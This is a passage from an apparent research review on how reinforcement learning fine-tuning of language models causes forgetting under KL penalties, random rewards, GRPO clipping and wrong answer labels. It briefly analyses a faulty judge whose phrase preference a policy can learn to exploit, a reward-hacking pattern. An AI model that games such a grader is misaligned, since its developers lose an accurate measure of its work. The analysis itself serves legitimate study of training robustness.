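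One of their own results fits the explanation poorly. They argue that prompts the model can't answer at all add harmful noise, so they removed those prompts before training, but forgetting increased from 2.3 to 4.5 points. This result doesn't refute the explanation, because removing prompts also changed the amount and mix of training data.

If selective updates do protect old skills, noisy rewards should weaken the protection. When a model answers a prompt correctly all eight times, correct rewards produce no update. But if the checker flips 10% of its verdicts, the eight rewards are mixed 57% of the time, and each mixed group triggers an update that teaches the model nothing. When the checker rejects just one answer, that answer's advantage is −2.65 and the others get 0.38 each. These updates average out to zero because each answer is equally likely to be the one rejected, so any harm would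 have to come from random drift. None of this follows from the distance account, so the two explanations are easier to tell apart with noisy feedback than with correct feedback.

### Evidence against distance as a complete explanation

Chen and colleagues tested the distance account in their experiments and found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. GRPO had both smaller divergences and less forgetting than SFT, as the account predicts, but other comparisons didn't fit it. For example, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained by SFT on its own answers to general knowledge questions had a divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points on other tasks. The same model trained with GRPO on the arithmetic game had a divergence of 70.6 and lost nothing. Some of the mismatch may come from comparing different tasks, since longer answers can accumulate more divergence, and from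 estimating the divergence on only 100 examples.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge to the idea that reinforcement learning protects old skills in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, arguing that earlier tests were too easy. Lai and colleagues used datasets released two to seven years before their model, whose pre-training data may have included similar material. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better*, which also reported less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with SFT, used jigsaw puzzles as its new task.

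Luo and colleagues instead trained vision-language models on five datasets from 2025, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. The table shows a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the five tasks, in percent. They tested the model on each task right after training on it, then on all five at the end. GSPO is related to GRPO, and CPO is Luo and colleagues' own method.

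| Method | Straight after each task | At the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.77 | 40.30 | 22.47 |
| GSPO | 70.07 | 55.93 | 14.14 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.34 | 48.46 | 10.88 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.67 | 52.15 | 6.52 |
| CPO | 69.73 | 67.32 | 2.41 |

Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting than SFT, but far more than in earlier studies. Pre-trained abilities also declined, as average accuracy on 11 outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 50.9% with GSPO.

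They argue that researchers should measure drift on old tasks, not the new one. Let $\tilde\pi$ be the policy before training on the new task and $\pi$ the policy afterwards. If $\bar D$ is the average KL divergence per word fragment (token) on the old task, $H$ the maximum answer length in tokens and $B$ the range of possible rewards, the change in average reward on the old task is limited by

$$|\eta(\tilde\pi) - \eta(\pi)| \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

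For answers of up to 100 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, a drift of 0.0002 nats per token on the old task limits the loss on that task to 10 percentage points. At 0.02 nats per token, the limit is 100 points, which doesn't rule out any loss. Small drift on the old task therefore rules out serious forgetting, but large drift doesn't prove that any has occurred. Drift on the new task doesn't limit forgetting in this way unless the two tasks are similar enough.

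Luo and colleagues found that CPO drifted less than GSPO on old tasks and also forgot less. This is consistent with their argument, but they didn't test whether old-task drift predicts forgetting better than new-task drift across many runs, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for their alternatives. Measuring old-task drift also requires prompts from the old tasks, which developers may not have.

CPO avoids that need by penalising further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights hardly helped, with a final accuracy of 56.15%. The total size of weight changes may therefore have predicted forgetting so poorly in the digit task because it does not reflect which weights changed.

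*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* raises a problem for both measures of drift. It compares circuits, the sets of attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that a model relies on for a task. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on science questions kept about 52% of its original circuit after SFT and 68% after reinforcement learning. The model trained with reinforcement learning also retained more of its earlier abilities, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original model's.

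This is weaker evidence against Shenfeld and colleagues than it first appears, because the study measured divergence on the old tasks and their claim is about divergence on the new one. It is more relevant to the measure Luo and colleagues favour, but it doesn't contradict their formula, which only sets an upper limit on the loss. The study used one model and started reinforcement learning from the SFT version of it, so it didn't compare the two methods from the same starting point.

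### What a KL penalty protects and what it costs

If distance contributes to forgetting, an obvious remedy is to penalise it. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues did so in *Video PreTraining* (2022), where a policy learned to play Minecraft by imitating videos and was then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. They worried that the policy would lose skills such as smelting iron before it got far enough in the game to use them, so they added a KL penalty that kept it close to a frozen copy of the pre-trained policy.

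A penalty on distance from the starting policy works even when the rewards are wrong, because it doesn't depend on them. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight $\beta$, the best policy under the penalised objective is at most $1/\beta$ nats from the starting policy. This limit is 4 nats for a weight of 0.25 and 1,000 nats for the weight of 0.001 that Cai and colleagues used.

However, the penalty applies to good changes as well as bad ones, so it also restricts learning from correct rewards. The next table shows the final share of right answers under the penalised objective, starting from 40%, with a perfect checker and with the earlier judge that gives higher scores to answers with a certain opening phrase.

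| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Perfect checker | Faulty judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 49% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 67% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 66% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 0.4% |

A smaller penalty is always better for the new task when the checker is perfect, but a moderate penalty works best with the faulty judge, because it lets the policy drop its ordinary mistakes without learning to use the phrase that the judge scores slightly higher. The best penalty weight depends on how wrong the feedback is, which developers often don't know.

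When rewards are correct, experiments have found that penalizing distance from the starting policy does little to preserve old skills. Chen and colleagues trained models with and without a penalty and saw similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Lai and colleagues found that removing the penalty barely changed average accuracy on the seven tasks (59.5% compared with 60.0%), but training became unstable and they had to restart it several times. They also tested whether the model claims to see objects that aren't there. When the model reasoned before answering, accuracy was 74.2% without the penalty and 88.5% with it. When it answered directly, accuracy was 87.6% without the penalty and 84.0% with it.

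Luo and colleagues conclude that the usual penalty fails to prevent forgetting because it applies only to prompts from the new task. Their results for the 4-billion-parameter model are more favourable, with the penalty lowering accuracy by 0.67 points straight after training but raising it by 3.69 points at the end. They report no consistent gain in final accuracy across model sizes. They also say that Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to the penalty, although the main experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues used no penalty.

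These results may understate how useful a penalty is when feedback is wrong. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models trained with GRPO forgot little even without a penalty, so adding one could have prevented little loss. The model that Cai and colleagues trained on noisy rewards lost far more, and a stronger penalty might have helped it.

### Testing the distance account with noisy rewards

None of these studies varied feedback noise. The digit task would be an easy place to start, because its network is small and the curve for correct feedback already exists. Researchers could flip the parity reward at several rates, repeat the training runs and plot accuracy on clothing against KL divergence.

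If the noisy runs fell on the existing curve, noise would affect forgetting only by changing how far the policy moves. If they showed more forgetting at the same distance, noise would also be causing forgetting that new-task divergence doesn't capture, perhaps by randomly changing weights in ways that barely affect the network's outputs on the digits. A second set of runs could give the same number of wrong rewards but concentrate them on particular labels, such as by rejecting 8 whenever the network uses it for an even digit. The filtering calculation predicts that these networks would move further from the starting policy than networks with independent flips, even at the same accuracy on digits.

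## Random rewards and the effect of sampling noise

Independent flips leave the average update pointing in the right direction, but each actual update uses a limited number of sampled answers, and their errors rarely cancel out. The remaining error pushes the policy in a random direction. This effect is clearest with completely random rewards. They carry no information about the answers, so any change in the policy must come from chance or from the training algorithm.

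### Why random rewards still move the policy

In policy-gradient training, each sampled answer $y$ contributes its reward $r$ times $\nabla\log\pi(y)$, the change in the weights that would make the answer more likely. If the reward is independent of the answer, the expected contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)] = \mathbb{E}[r]\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}[r]\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = 0$$

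The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Subtracting a baseline doesn't change the result, since the same argument applies to any number that doesn't depend on the answer.

Even if the updates from random rewards average zero, each one can still move the policy. The policy wanders because each update starts where the last one ended and nothing pulls it back.

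A short calculation shows how far it wanders under plain gradient ascent. Suppose each update averages over $B$ answers whose advantages are pure noise with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. One answer's contribution then has covariance $\sigma^2F$, where $F=\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi\,\nabla\log\pi^\top]$ is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. Averaging over the batch divides the covariance by $B$. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, the total change in the weights, $\Delta\theta$, has covariance $\eta^2T\sigma^2F/B$, as long as the policy has moved so little that $F$ is roughly constant. For small changes, the KL divergence from the starting policy is about $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta$, so its expected value is

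$$\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}] \approx \frac{\eta^2\,T\,\sigma^2\,\text{tr}(F^2)}{2B}$$

For example, a policy might have a single weight that sets the log-odds between two equally likely phrasings, so that $F=0.25$. With a step size of 0.1, eight answers per update and a noise variance of 1, the expected divergence after 1,000 steps is 0.04 nats. That corresponds to one phrasing's probability moving by chance from 50% to about 64% or 36%.

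The formula changes an earlier conclusion about flips. A flip rate of 30% shrinks the expected update to 40% of its clean size. On average, a developer can compensate by training 2.5 times as long, but that also multiplies the random drift by 2.5, before counting any extra variance from the flips. Making each step 2.5 times larger instead would multiply the drift by 6.25. Training 2.5 times as long with 2.5 times as many answers per update would leave the drift unchanged but require more data.

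The same calculation gives the expected divergence on an old task, with $\text{tr}(F_{\text{old}}F_{\text{new}})$ in place of $\text{tr}(F^2)$, where $F_{\text{new}}$ describes the fine-tuning prompts and $F_{\text{old}}$ describes the old task's prompts. Noise in the new rewards disturbs an old skill only if the two tasks depend on some of the same weights.

Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update according to the recent size of its gradients. This makes steps relatively larger when gradients are small, so the formula doesn't predict the drift in a real run. The formula mainly shows that repeated small errors can add up even when they have no average direction.

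### Noise on a prompt the model has mastered

The drift is easiest to see in the earlier example of a checker that flips 10% of its verdicts on a prompt the model answers correctly all eight times. No group should produce an update, but 57% do:

| Answers wrongly rejected | Probability | Advantage of each rejected answer | Advantage of each accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 38% | −2.65 | 0.38 |
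| 2 | 15% | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| 3 or more | 4% | −1.29 or weaker | 0.77 or stronger |

All these answers are correct, so the updates only shift probability among correct answers. GRPO makes these shifts larger because, after subtracting the group's mean, it divides by the group's standard deviation. The division raises the variance of the advantages across all groups from 0.08 to 0.57, which means seven times as much drift in the formula above. Cai and colleagues left out this division in their corrected runs, so the extra drift may be one reason their uncorrected Llama model forgot so much more.

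Models also forget how to solve prompts they had mastered when the rewards are correct. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang et al., 2026) uses the term correct-set turnover for a model learning to solve some problems while losing others. In the study, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model, was trained with GRPO. Its validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of previously solved problems it got wrong kept rising. Updates from other prompts change the shared weights, and a mastered prompt provides no reward gradient to counteract those changes until the model starts getting it wrong.

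In one run, Qin and colleagues revisited previously mastered prompts and found both right and wrong answers in 269 of 1,275 cases (21%). Chance alone could produce a figure like this. A model that solves a prompt 97% of the time will often answer correctly on all eight attempts, and even if the model doesn't change, 22% of later groups of eight will contain at least one mistake.

They found stronger evidence in a controlled comparison that started from one checkpoint and reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The model solved fewer of the prompts perfectly when they returned after a delay, and the gap grew with the delay. Chance mistakes would affect both schedules equally, so they don't explain the gap. Their remedy, ReMind, puts mastered prompts back into training and keeps revisiting any on which the model's performance has dropped.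 With reviews making up about 2% of all training prompts, ReMind raised average accuracy on eight image-text benchmarks from 60.25% with plain GRPO to 64.06%.

Qin and colleagues did not vary reward noise, but the table suggests two ways it could make turnover worse. A mastered prompt would drift under its own false updates as well as those from other prompts. A system like ReMind would also waste reviews, because a checker that flips 10% of its verdicts would make 57% of perfectly retained prompts look partly forgotten.

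### An experiment that corrupts rewards and measures forgetting

In *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) varied reward noise and measured what a policy forgot, but only in a small simulated classifier. In their model, every prompt has a right answer and a wrong one, and each can be worded in six ways. For 2+2, for instance, "4" and "four" are two wordings of the same answer. The paper calls the choice between answers semantics and the choice between wordings style.

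The policy scores each wording and outputs the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of a part shared by all wordings of an answer and a part specific to that wording, so a change in style can change the answer. Suppose the shared part is 1.0 for the right answer and 0.6 for the wrong one, and the wording-specific parts start at zero. If training adds 0.5 to one wording of the wrong answer, that wording scores 1.1 and the policy outputs it, even though the right answer still has the larger shared part.

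Forgetting can happen without any wrong feedback. In one simulation, Liang and colleagues used SFT on correct demonstrations that overwhelmingly used one wording for one of the two answers. The error rate on the old task rose from zero to 13.4%, then fell to 1.25% with much longer training. With correct rewards and exact averages, reinforcement learning kept the error at zero because it rewarded all correct wordings equally.

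For the test of wrong rewards, they trained the policy with reinforcement learning on eight tasks in a row. All the tasks had the same rule for which answer was right, but different typical prompts. Forgetting was the drop from the policy's best earlier accuracy on a task to its accuracy at the end, averaged over the earlier tasks and scored with correct labels. They used flip rates of 0%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and two kinds of flip:

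- A class flip reverses the rewards of all 12 wordings of a prompt together. Every wording of the wrong answer then earns a reward, and no wording of the right one does.
- Token flips reverse each wording's reward independently, so the policy may earn a reward for "4" but not for "four".

They ran each version in two ways. The finite-sample runs used 25 prompts per task, one per update, with 50 random seeds. The other runs averaged each update over 10,000 fresh prompts, which removes nearly all the sampling noise.

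With 10,000 prompts per update, the policy forgot little at any flip rate. In the finite-sample runs, token flips caused more forgetting than class flips. Liang and colleagues plot and describe this difference but don't give its size.

At a rate of 20%, both kinds of flip shrink the expected gap between right and wrong answers to 60% of its clean size. Because their average effect is the same, the additional forgetting from token flips must come from the random part of the updates. By a simple calculation, token flips at this rate give the six correct wordings different rewards on 74% of prompts, which gives the policy random preferences in style. Class flips never do this, although they disturb the choice between right and wrong more. So in this model, noise causes the most forgetting when it gives different rewards to outputs that mean the same thing.

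A second test used correct rewards but varied the number of outputs the policy sampled per prompt from 1 to 1,024. With more samples, forgetting moved closer to its level with exact averages. When the policy samples a single output and is rewarded for it, that wording's score rises and the scores of the other five fall. These changes average to zero if all six wordings are equally likely, and their variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples.

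However, once chance has made one of the six wordings more likely, correct rewards can strengthen that preference. In this model, the expected update to a correct wording is proportional to its current probability, so a wording with a probability of 60% gains three times as much as one with 20%.

Liang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far the weights drift from the shared rule. The bound grows with the square of the step size and the number of steps, as in the estimate for plain gradient ascent. The proof covers noise from sampling prompts but not wrong rewards.

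It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The policy is linear, its output is a single token, and the representation of each prompt never changes. Training uses neither GRPO's normalization nor clipping, a limit on updates discussed below. The old and new tasks never conflict, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a wrong reward teaches something that contradicts an old skill. The distinction between the two kinds of flip should still be useful. A checker that misreads individual answers resembles token flips, and if the result carries over, larger batches would reduce the damage. The experiment gives no reason to expect forgetting on the scale seen in Cai and colleagues' Llama model.

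### When the algorithm gives random rewards a direction

Some algorithms turn random rewards into a consistent change, even though random drift should help as often as it hurts. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 with 50% probability, regardless of its content. Accuracy on the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

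Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, 65% of its responses included code, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If accuracy within each type of response had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy to about 59%, accounting for roughly half of the gain.

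Shao and colleagues tested whether code helps by making models begin with a sentence saying they would use Python. Without any training, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. The same difference appeared with random rewards, which mostly failed to improve Llama and OLMo2 models and made some worse. Most of these models never used code, and one OLMo2 model that used it in 98% of its responses was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without.

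Random rewards don't push the model in any direction on average, so something else must have favoured code. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping. GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. If a token's probability has risen more than 20% above its value at the start of the batch, clipping blocks further upward updates but still allows downward ones. If it has fallen more than 20% below that value, only upward updates have an effect. Upward and downward updates would otherwise cancel out on average under random rewards, so clipping adds an average push back towards the starting value.

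Clipping affects common and rare tokens differently. It can't push down a token that starts with a probability of 85%, because the probability would first have to reach 102%, but it pushes the token up whenever its probability falls below 68%. It pushes down a token that starts at 2% as soon as its probability passes 2.4%. Clipping therefore tends to favour the tokens the model already produces most often.

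To test this, the researchers removed clipping in three ways. Two of the methods made only one update per batch, so no token could leave its allowed range. Accuracy stayed within a stable range in these runs, but they also made only an eighth as many updates. The third method, deleting the clipping step, gave erratic results, and some runs still reached high accuracy by chance. The average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose during training with clipping and stayed about the same without it. Shao and colleagues presented clipping as a hypothesis in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, and as the explanation in the revised version, from February 2026.

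Normalization also amplifies the effect of random rewards. The model still improved, though at a different speed, when only one answer in a thousand was rewarded. At that rate, only 1.6% of 16-answer groups contain a single reward, but the rewarded answer in such a group has an advantage of 3.87.

### The dispute over clipping

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared four algorithms on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Two of them, RLoo and REBEL, follow the true policy gradient, which is zero on average under random rewards. RLoo compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt and uses no clipping. RLoo and REBEL both kept accuracy flat under random rewards and raised it under correct ones. The other two were GRPO and PPO, the older method that introduced the kind of clipping GRPO uses. Under random rewards, both could change accuracy considerably, and GRPO raised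 it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

They also tested a choice between two options that were equally good on average. GRPO tended to favour whichever option was more likely at the start, while REINFORCE, which has no clipping, showed no preference. This agrees with Shao and colleagues' claim that GRPO strengthens existing behaviour, but suggests the effect on accuracy is unreliable. Flat accuracy doesn't prove that RLOO and REBEL left the policy unchanged, because a policy can drift between equally accurate ways of answering.

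Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They repeated the experiment with the same model, training data and learning rate, and found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved in runs without clipping and could fall in runs with it. They also calculated that the ordinary part of each answer's contribution is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

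That ratio doesn't settle the question, because the ordinary part has a random direction under random rewards, while the correction may have a consistent one. Over $n$ answers, random contributions grow in proportion to $\sqrt n$ and consistent ones in proportion to $n$. At a ratio of 17, a fully consistent correction would equal the ordinary part after about 300 answers, and each batch in Shao and colleagues' experiment had 1,024. The training runs are better evidence against the clipping explanation, but they used a different prompt. Shao and colleagues found that this model's initial accuracy is very sensitive to the prompt.

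Chen, Li and colleagues argue instead that clipping reduces entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and could rise without it. They show why with a policy that chooses between two options. Without clipping, random rewards make the policy less varied on average if the more likely option has a probability below 82.4%, and more varied if the probability is above that. An unclipped policy that almost always picks the same option therefore tends to start picking it less often, and clipping counteracts this.

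Lower entropy doesn't guarantee higher accuracy. When Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder competition problems with random rewards, its accuracy fluctuated without meaningful improvement. When a stronger model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, was trained without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before unusually large updates caused a sharp drop. So random rewards can improve some models outside the Qwen-Math family, and they don't always need clipping to do so.

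Their explanation is that a stronger model gives fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce by accident. For a group of $G$ answers of which $n_c$ are right, they define the damage as the advantage that the right answers lose compared with correct rewards. Its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the damage is 4 when eight are right and 1.75 when fourteen are right, which helps explain why strong models fluctuate less. But the damage is also 1.75 when only two are right, and the expected damage always equals the advantage that correct rewards would have given. Right answers therefore have an expected advantage of zero, so the formula alone can't explain why accuracy would rise on average.

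A third explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and completed 54.6% of them accurately, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Checking the Checkers* calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. Even if memorised problems explain part of the gain, random rewards would still be bringing out something the model learned in pre-training.

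### What random rewards reveal about a model

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used random rewards to test what a model is close to being able to do. They fine-tuned versions of OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in its training, on arithmetic word problems. The earliest versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. With versions saved after the model had begun training on a more selective mix of data, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy. Memorised answers can't fully explain this effect, because the problems were newly generated.

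To find out whether the answers or the model mattered more, they gave two versions of the model the same answers and the same random rewards, with 16 runs for each combination. The earlier version came from the end of general pre-training, and the later one came from just after the switch to the more selective data.

| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best run after | Average gain (points) |
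|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from identical training, so the number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward can't be the only cause. But the best runs make the gains look more reliable than they are. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points, so the other fifteen gained an average of only 0.4.

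Another test replaced the question text with random tokens. When the prompts kept an instruction to solve a maths problem, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in one of the 32 runs. When the prompts contained only random tokens, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Noise in training on one kind of prompt can therefore change behaviour on another if the two have enough in common. Mao and colleagues looked for gains in arithmetic and did not measure forgetting, but noise could damage old skills in the same way.

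### Loss hidden by a higher score

Evidence from language models suggests that random rewards strengthen part of the policy's behaviour rather than erase it as a whole. Shao and colleagues' Qwen model became more accurate, but its responses without code fell from 35% of the total to about 4%. This shift alone implies a KL divergence of at least 0.47 nats between the distributions of responses with and without code before and after training. A developer who measured only accuracy would miss the loss of this behaviour, which would matter to anyone who needed explanations in plain language.

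Correct rewards also increased the use of code at first, but its share gradually fell as the model became better at solving problems without it. With random rewards, the share stayed high. This suggests that partly wrong rewards could narrow the model's ways of answering more than correct ones do, even if the noise is not biased in any direction, because they weaken the signal that would otherwise restore other useful approaches.

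Neither Shao and colleagues nor Oertell and colleagues tested skills outside mathematics, so it is unknown whether the narrowing damages those too. Liang and colleagues found forgetting from undirected noise, but in a classifier with no clipping and only 12 possible outputs. A direct test would be to train two copies of a language model on random rewards, one with GRPO and one with RLoo, and measure their unrelated skills throughout training. If the GRPO model lost more of these skills at the same accuracy in mathematics, GRPO's bias would be the more likely cause. If both models lost skills in proportion to the number of updates, and lost less with larger batches, random drift would better explain the loss.

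## Language models trained on partly wrong answer labels

Training sets in which some of the reference answers, or labels, are wrong are more common in practice than completely random rewards, which are rare. Researchers disagree about how much harm wrong labels do. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped 40% of the rewards while training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics. Accuracy still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when the rewards were correct. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on questions whose labels were all wrong. Its accuracy was 9 points lower than with correct labels on MATH-500 and 10 points lower on AIME, a harder American school competition. Their appendix gives the AIME gap as 11.4 points and reports that the model's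 answers on AIME were about 30% shorter.

All these scores are for mathematics, so they show how well the models learned the training task, not whether they forgot anything else.

### How a wrong label differs from a flipped reward

A wrong label affects the grading of every answer to a question, whereas a flipped reward affects only one answer. The automatic check compares each answer with the label, so it rejects all correct answers and accepts any answer that matches the wrong label. The table gives the average reward for each kind of answer to a hypothetical question.

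| Feedback | Right answer | Common mistake | Other mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% of rewards flipped at random | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Label gives the common mistake | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Label gives an answer the model never produces | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Random flips average out over enough samples, but a wrong label causes the same errors every time the question comes up, so more training on that question can't correct them. Zhu and Kang therefore object that the random flips used by Lv and colleagues don't resemble ordinary RLVR, where the check is usually a fixed rule.

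Across a whole dataset, though, wrong labels aren't necessarily more harmful than randomly flipped rewards. If 40% of the questions have wrong labels, the other 60% still give correct rewards, whereas flipping 40% of the rewards at random weakens the signal on every question. Which does more harm depends on how much the model's learning on one question carries over to others.

### Why the results are closer than they seem

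Much of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing results at 40% noise with results at 100%. When Zhu and Kang made 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by 1.5 points. With half the labels wrong, accuracy was a little over 3 points below the clean run on MATH-500. The 3-point loss that Lv and colleagues found at 40% is within that range, even though the two kinds of noise work differently.

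The 72% score is also weaker evidence of learning from correct answers than it seems. Lv and colleagues trained another copy of the model with rewards only for phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. It reached over 70%. Checking the answers perfectly therefore added less than 5 points over that, and flipping 40% of the rewards lowered the score by 3 points. Most of the rise from 5% probably came from getting the model to reason and answer in a usable form, which even very noisy rewards can do.

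Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on supposedly incorrect labels, and it came within 5 points of the clean run on MATH-500. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those labels and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original dataset listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to match the same answer written in a different format.

The researchers then cleaned the whole dataset. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a rule-based program and a GPT-5 judge compared the "incorrect" labels with those lists. The cleaning removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. They found no errors by the judge in a final sample of 100, so its error rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence.

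Correct labels hidden among the wrong ones would make noise look less harmful, but they probably don't explain the whole difference. If accuracy falls steadily between 10% and 100% noise, making 16.4% of the labels correct would add about 1.5 points, while the difference between losing 5 points and losing 9 is about 4. Training on the uncleaned labels with the same settings would show how much the cleaning changed the result.

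Differences in training may explain some of the remaining difference in results. Shao and colleagues updated the policy eight times per batch and attributed part of the gain from random rewards to clipping. Zhu and Kang made one update per batch, so clipping had almost no effect. By inference, this also weakens their finding that improved algorithms don't help with noisy labels, because two of the five algorithms they tested, DAPO and SAPO, change how clipping works. A third is the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, which GRPO's normalization would cancel. The published settings turn normalization off only for a different method.

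Memorised test problems may have helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B improve with random rewards, but they are less likely to explain the harm from wrong labels. Zhu and Kang also tested the model on AIME and AMC, another school competition, including the 2025 AIME and 2024 AMC problems, which appeared after the model's release. The loss was about as large on these competitions as on MATH-500.

They found similar harm from human mistakes in a different task, translating questions into database queries. They corrected 372 of 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used dataset, then trained five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected version. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original labels. This result doesn't depend on artificial noise or memorised mathematics problems, but the experiment again measured performance only on the trained task.

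### Why a model's own mistakes are easy to learn

The wrong labels in the mathematics experiment came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself, so the model could already produce them. During training, its average reward was about two and a half times as high with the wrong labels as with the correct ones. Its outputs also became less varied. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which rewarding familiar mistakes makes the model less likely to try better answers.

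Learning wrong answers is different from forgetting other skills. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 20% of the time, and various other wrong answers the rest of the time. If the label is that particular wrong answer, training the model to give only that answer moves the policy by $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats. Training it to give only the right answer would move the policy by $\ln(1/0.2)$, or 1.61 nats. If distance from the starting policy predicts forgetting, learning the wrong answer should therefore damage other skills less than learning the right one.

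The model's most likely answer is wrong both before and after training, so a test that allows only one attempt may show no loss, but a test that allows several would. With 16 attempts, for example, the model would get the right answer at least once 97% of the time before training and never afterwards.

Zhu and Kang found that training a model on entirely wrong labels raised its accuracy on a single attempt. But when they allowed several attempts and counted a problem as solved if any was right, the model scored up to 6.1 points lower than before training. Training on correct labels raised the score however many attempts they allowed. This is direct evidence that wrong labels can remove existing ability, although the ability was in mathematics, the subject of the training.

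The shorter answers are weaker evidence of forgetting. On AIME, the model averaged 1,343 tokens after training on correct labels and 932 after training on wrong ones. Even 10% wrong labels shortened the answers by 76 tokens. These figures compare trained models with each other, so a model trained on wrong labels may never have learned to reason at length, rather than having lost the habit.

Labels unrelated to the question did far more damage than labels taken from the model's own mistakes. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as labels, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. They stopped training after two passes through the data because performance had collapsed.

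That collapse is surprising because the model would rarely match a random number. If each answer has at most a one in a thousand chance of matching, only about one question in each batch of 64 produces any reward. The random drift described in the previous section might explain the collapse, but the experiment doesn't test this.

### Labels the policy can and cannot reach

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong label active if the policy has some chance of giving that answer, and inactive if it has none. With an inactive label, every answer the policy gives gets a reward of 0, so the policy learns nothing from the question. Training on an active label makes the policy more likely to give that wrong answer.

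In practice, the difference is a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any answer some probability. With eight answers per question, a wrong label that the model produces 10% of the time matches at least one answer in 57% of groups. At 1% the figure is 8%, and at 0.1% it is below 1%. A label can also become active during training if the policy starts producing it more often.

To compare inactive and active noise, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with between 10% and 90% of the labels wrong. For inactive noise, they used text that the model was unlikely to produce. For active noise, they used one of the model's own wrong answers as the label, after it had answered. This guarantees a reward for a mistake, so it is harsher than a fixed set of human errors. But it may reward different mistakes at different times, which would entrench any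 one of them less.

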